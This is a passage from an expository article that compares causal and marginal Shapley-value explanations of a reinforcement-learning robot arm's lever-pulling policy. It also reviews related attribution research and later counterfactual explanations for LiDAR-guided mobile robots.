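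The ordering may be wrong for this moment. The joints affect the lever angle while the gripper is moving the lever. Before the grasp, the lever normally stays at its starting angle and the policy moves the arm to reach the lever, so the lever angle influences the joint angles through the policy's earlier actions. Causal SHAP used one ordering for every time step, so it could have credited the joint angles with information that came from the lever. Remman and colleagues did not test this possibility.

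The joint angles were again generally more important under causal SHAP and the distances under KernelSHAP, but some joints did not fit this pattern. The elbow angle had about the same values under both methods. For the wrist movement, the wrist angle had a larger value under KernelSHAP than under causal SHAP, even though this action controls the wrist. Placing a feature early in the ordering does not always give it a larger Shapley value, because its direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

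### Pulling the lever

The contrast was clearest just after the grasp, when the arm began to pull the lever towards the target. Under KernelSHAP, the two distances accounted for more than half of the total magnitude of the Shapley values for the shoulder movement, the elbow movement and the gripper command. Causal SHAP again gave more weight to the joint angles.

This is the result the ordering would produce if the network relied mainly on the distances, since the joint angles would share the credit for them. It would also fit a network that used the joint angles directly, if the marginal values understated that use. The method of Heskes and colleagues could have helped to distinguish these cases because it separates direct from indirect effects, but Remman and colleagues reported only the total for each feature.

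### The target angle and the gripper opening

Remman and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in their causal model. The first concerns the target angle, which they say has no causal connection with any other feature, but which the software still requires them to place in the causal ordering. If it had come last, it could have received indirect effects from every other feature, so they put it first and expected its estimated influence on the others to be almost zero.

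The results were consistent with that expectation. In all three events, the target angle's Shapley values were about the same under causal SHAP as under KernelSHAP, so its indirect effects were probably small.

An example from Heskes and colleagues shows why such a placement can be harmless. A network has two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs 1 only if they differ. When the output is 1, each input has a causal Shapley value of 1/4. Placing the first input before the second in the ordering does not change these values, because setting one input still reveals nothing about the other. Asymmetric Shapley values, an alternative by Frye, Rowat and Feige, would change to 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, because they average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

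The second weakness is that the ordering lets the joint angles affect the gripper opening, although bending the arm does not open or close the gripper. The software could not represent two features that both affect a third unless one of them also affected the other. This weakness is potentially more serious because the gripper opening and the joint angles are probably correlated in the recordings. For example, when the robot grasps a lever, the gripper closes once the arm has reached it. Causal SHAP may therefore have attributed some of the gripper opening's effect to the joint angles, which would have contributed to the shift that Remman and colleagues reported.

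They proposed that future versions should handle independent features and let users rule out particular connections. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general solution. It fits a single model that can estimate the effect of any intervention, provided the data and the causal graph determine that effect. This makes these Shapley values feasible for complex graphs. An engineer using such a graph could leave the target angle unconnected to the other features and omit the link from the joints to the gripper.

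Remman and colleagues concluded that including indirect effects and some knowledge of the system can produce explanations that agree better with human intuition. They ran no user study, so they judged this by their own intuition. They considered the approach especially suitable for robotics, where causal relations are important and engineers often already know them.

They also recognised that the force plots would mainly help specialists. For other users they suggested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change in a situation for the controller to act differently. The publication list on NTNU's *Sindre Benjamin Remman* page shows that Remman and Lekkas pursued this idea in 2025 and 2026, for mobile robots that sense their surroundings with lasers.

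## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

KernelSHAP gave more weight to the distances and causal SHAP to the joint angles. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, asking which method is right is usually ill-posed, because each rests on its own assumptions about what importance means. Attribution methods often disagree. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

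### The network or the whole robot

Marginal values describe how the network responds to the numbers it receives. Causal values describe the network together with the arm that produces those numbers. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, clarify such differences by asking what it would mean for a feature to have no importance at all. A feature is irrelevant to a function $f$ if the function can do without it:

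$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for every } x,$$

where $x_{-j}$ is the input without feature $j$. It is causally irrelevant to a response $Y$ if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged:

$$P(Y\mid do(X_j=a))=P(Y\mid do(X_j=b))\quad\text{for all } a,b.$$

Suppose $Y$ is the shoulder command and the network ignores the elbow angle. The elbow angle is then irrelevant by the first definition but relevant by the second, because bending the real elbow moves the gripper, which changes the distances and therefore the command. Raskutti and colleagues regard these as different scientific questions and advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods are known to address the same question.

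The extra credit given to the joint angles in the 2022 study therefore does not show that the network uses them. Remman and colleagues also mixed the two questions. They wanted attributions based on a more complete physical description of the system, which concerns the robot and the network together. But they preferred the causal result because a controller needs to know where its joints are, and that reason concerns the network's inputs.

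Beechey and colleagues defend methods that can credit unused inputs. They argue that trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a completely unused one is rare outside contrived examples. They add that the policy's response to a hybrid state that could never occur has no clear meaning. The first argument is weaker when the question is how much the network uses an input, because a policy could use the joint angles very slightly and still have large causal values for them.

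Their own example shows how much the choice of method can change the credit each feature gets. A self-driving car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car always follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Without any information from the sign, the probability of a right turn is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide at the first junction. The marginal method gives all of it to the arrow, while the conditional method gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each, because on this route either one is enough to tell which way the car will turn.

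*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* calls the choice between marginal and conditional values unsettled and argues that they measure different quantities. Causal values measure a third, the effect of intervening on the robot. An engineer deciding whether the policy needs the joint angles as inputs would learn more from the marginal values.

### Agreement with intuition

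In 2021, Remman and Lekkas hoped SHAP would show whether the policy had learned behaviour that matches human intuition. The 2022 study instead used intuition as the standard for judging the explanations. Each use is reasonable, but they conflict. Engineers who choose a method because it assigns high importance to the joint angles cannot then cite its results as evidence that the policy relies on them. A method chosen this way could also make a strange policy look sensible.

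The evidence for the causal explanations was thin. It covered three moments from a single policy, with no user study and no independent account of how the policy worked to check the explanations against.

The joint angles may not be the more intuitive features either. Remman and Lekkas suggested in 2021 that replacing joint angles with positions in space, which people understand more easily, might improve explanations. The distances from the gripper to the lever are already spatial features, so someone could reasonably find KernelSHAP's account of the pull, which relies mainly on these distances, the more natural one.

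People can also find reasons for incorrect Shapley values. Beechey and colleagues report that in a 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's x and y coordinates. Their discussion still seemed to make sense of the values because it considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. In a later example, an agent was playing Minesweeper, and unopened squares that hid mines had negative Shapley values for its expected reward. The researchers treated their first interpretation, that these squares made the agent more likely to open them, as a hypothesis. A second set of Shapley values, for the probability of opening each square, supported it.

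The causal side's best reply is that engineers need explanations that identify causes they can act on. Suppose the robot's software calculates the distances from the measured joint angles, and the elbow sensor develops a fault. The error would affect the distances too, so even a network that ignored the elbow angle would give a different command. A marginal value of zero for the elbow would describe the network correctly but would not help engineers find the fault. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026), a short paper on human-robot interaction, likewise argues that robots' explanations must take account of the causal reasons behind sequences of decisions.

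That is a good reason to ask a causal question, but it does not show that the 2022 values are the correct answer to it, because a mistaken causal model can also give results that look right.

### Trusting the causal ordering

Remman and colleagues explained several of their results by a feature's position in the ordering. To that extent, the results reflect what the researchers assumed before they examined the network.

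However, leaving out the ordering would be worse for explaining the physical robot, because KernelSHAP treats the distances as unaffected when the arm bends. Even an imperfect ordering can partly correct that error.

The ordering is harder to defend over a whole episode than within a single time step. It lists each feature once, although a joint angle both results from earlier commands and influences the next one. Remman and colleagues also stated that the target angle has no causal connection with the other features. This is true within a single time step, because changing the target does not itself move the arm. Over a whole episode it is probably false, although they did not discuss this and it is an inference from how the task works. The policy reads the target at every step, so the target influences the first movements, and those movements determine the later joint angles. For example,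 the arm will probably approach the lever differently when it has to push it left than when it has to push it right.

Causal SHAP could in principle have included these effects, because the target came first in the ordering. The target's values were similar under both methods, which suggests that causal SHAP found almost none, but the data may have been too limited to reveal them. The background episodes contained only about 13 targets from which to estimate how the target affects the arm's posture.

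An alternative is to learn the causal relations from data. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, propose a way to do this, which shares its name with the method in the lever study but works differently. It starts with a graph that links every pair of variables. An established procedure, the PC algorithm, removes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent once certain others are known, and then works out the direction of as many remaining links as the data allow. A second procedure estimates the strength of each link by regression. The total effect $W_i$ of feature $i$ is the product of the strengths along each path from the feature to the outcome, summed over all paths. Each feature receives a weight,

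$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}.$$

The method samples missing features according to the graph, multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its weight, and rescales the results to add up to the correct total. On synthetic and real data, Ng and colleagues found that this reduced the credit given to features that merely correlate with the outcome.

The graph-learning algorithm would probably work poorly on the lever robot. The graph it learns cannot contain loops, but the robot's features influence one another in a loop over time. The distances are also a problem, because in the laboratory the three joint angles determined them exactly. Once the joint angles are known, the distances add no information about the command, so a perfect statistical test would lead the algorithm to remove the link from the distances to the command, even if the network used only the distances. Nobody has tried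 this on the lever data, but the example suggests that an engineer's knowledge of the arm is a better starting point.

Correlation can also make feature rankings unstable when researchers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. If two features are interchangeable, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders, so a ranking without ties that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. The order of such a pair reverses in half of all retrainings. The researchers surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable.

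The theorem concerns each feature's overall importance in a supervised model, which learns from examples with known answers. The lever studies explained individual actions of a fixed policy. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, so their result does not make the lever values wrong. The joint angles and distances each contain information that the other lacks, so they are not fully interchangeable and the figure of one half does not apply to them.

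Each lever study explained a single trained policy, which limits how far one can generalise from the result. Another training run might have produced a policy that relied more on the joint angles. Marginal values were higher for the distances in both studies, which is some evidence that the pattern is stable, but two policies with different sets of inputs are a very small sample.

### Beyond the single action

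Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, meaning the actions it chooses, from its outcomes, such as the total reward it collects. They class the 2022 study with earlier work that uses SHAP to explain behaviour, and argue that none of the earlier approaches explains outcomes.

Their method for outcomes hides some features from the agent whenever it is in the state of interest and lets it see everything in all other states. $v(S)$ is the resulting expected total reward. In the road-sign example, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect the reward. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected reward there is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, and the arrow and the distance each receive a Shapley value of 2.5.

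An explanation of this kind could have helped with the real arm's overshoots in 2021. Shapley values for the shoulder command can show which features raised it at a given moment, but not which caused the lever to go too far. Remman and Lekkas also chose to explain Episode 1, in which they reported no problems.

The lever studies set out to explain actions, so the lack of explanations for outcomes is a gap in their coverage rather than a mistake. Beechey and colleagues have not filled this gap for robot arms. They leave explaining outcomes with continuous actions to future work, and Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid was the limit of what they could feasibly calculate exactly.

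They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. This applies to causal SHAP too, because its causal information comes from the engineer who writes the ordering. The method uses that ordering to divide credit and does not discover the mechanism inside the network.

Citing Kumar and colleagues, Remman and Lekkas had also written in 2021 that feature attributions are limited because they describe only "why and not why not". People often explain an event by contrast, saying why the robot did one thing and not another. Shapley values do compare the policy's output with its average output, but that average is rarely the alternative a user has in mind.

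Remman and Lekkas continued to use SHAP for a time. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024), they applied it to a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that uses a laser scanner (LiDAR) to measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction. They grouped neighbouring laser points into clusters and coloured each cluster by its average SHAP value. Many decisions made sense, such as turning right because of an obstacle on the left. The most useful result was less intuitive. The policy also used information that people could not interpret, and the researchers discussed whether it had overfitted to the map on which they had collected the data.

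Remman and Lekkas's next method, in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025), directly answers "why not" questions by finding what would have made the robot act differently, for example by reversing. The program places imaginary circles and rectangles around the robot and calculates what the laser would measure. It combines these readings with the real ones, usually by keeping the shorter distance in each direction, and gives the result to the policy. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, searches for an arrangement that produces the action the user asked about. The user can also ask it to keep the readings close to the original ones.

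The shapes help avoid impossible inputs. Neighbouring laser readings usually come from the same object, but DiCE, an existing method for generating counterfactuals, did not preserve that pattern, so its readings looked like noise. The new method's readings resembled a real room. Remman and Lekkas acknowledged that the comparison arguably favoured their own method.

They also tested some of the explanations on a real robot:

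- With a clear path to the goal, they asked what would make the robot reverse. The counterfactuals they showed all placed an obstacle directly in front of it. When they put a cardboard box there, the robot did begin by reversing.
- With a large box in front of the robot, they looked for a change that would make it drive forward and perhaps crash. One counterfactual, oddly, added more obstacles in front. They placed a second box there, and the robot did start forward, but it then manoeuvred around both boxes.

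The second test revealed a limit that this method shares with the lever studies: one action may not predict what the robot does next.

In a third test, with simulated laser data, they studied why the policy often turned left. They generated 100 counterfactuals in which it would turn right, and every one had obstacles only on the left. Turning left was evidently the policy's default when nothing blocked the way. The counterfactuals describe this preference well but do not explain how training produced it.

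In 2026 Remman and Lekkas published *Realistic Multi-Step Counterfactual Explanations for Learning-Based 2D LiDAR Robot Control*, which NTNU lists as an article in IEEE Access. As the title indicates, it extends the approach to multiple steps.

In 2021, Remman and Lekkas forecast that unexplained controllers would be limited to toy problems and would stay out of safety-critical work. As of late 2026, the first part looks too pessimistic. Commercial legged robots walk with policies trained by reinforcement learning, and companies are trying learned controllers in factories, although nobody can fully explain these networks. The second part has held up better, and in 2025 Beechey and colleagues still described the lack of explanations as an obstacle to safety-critical use.
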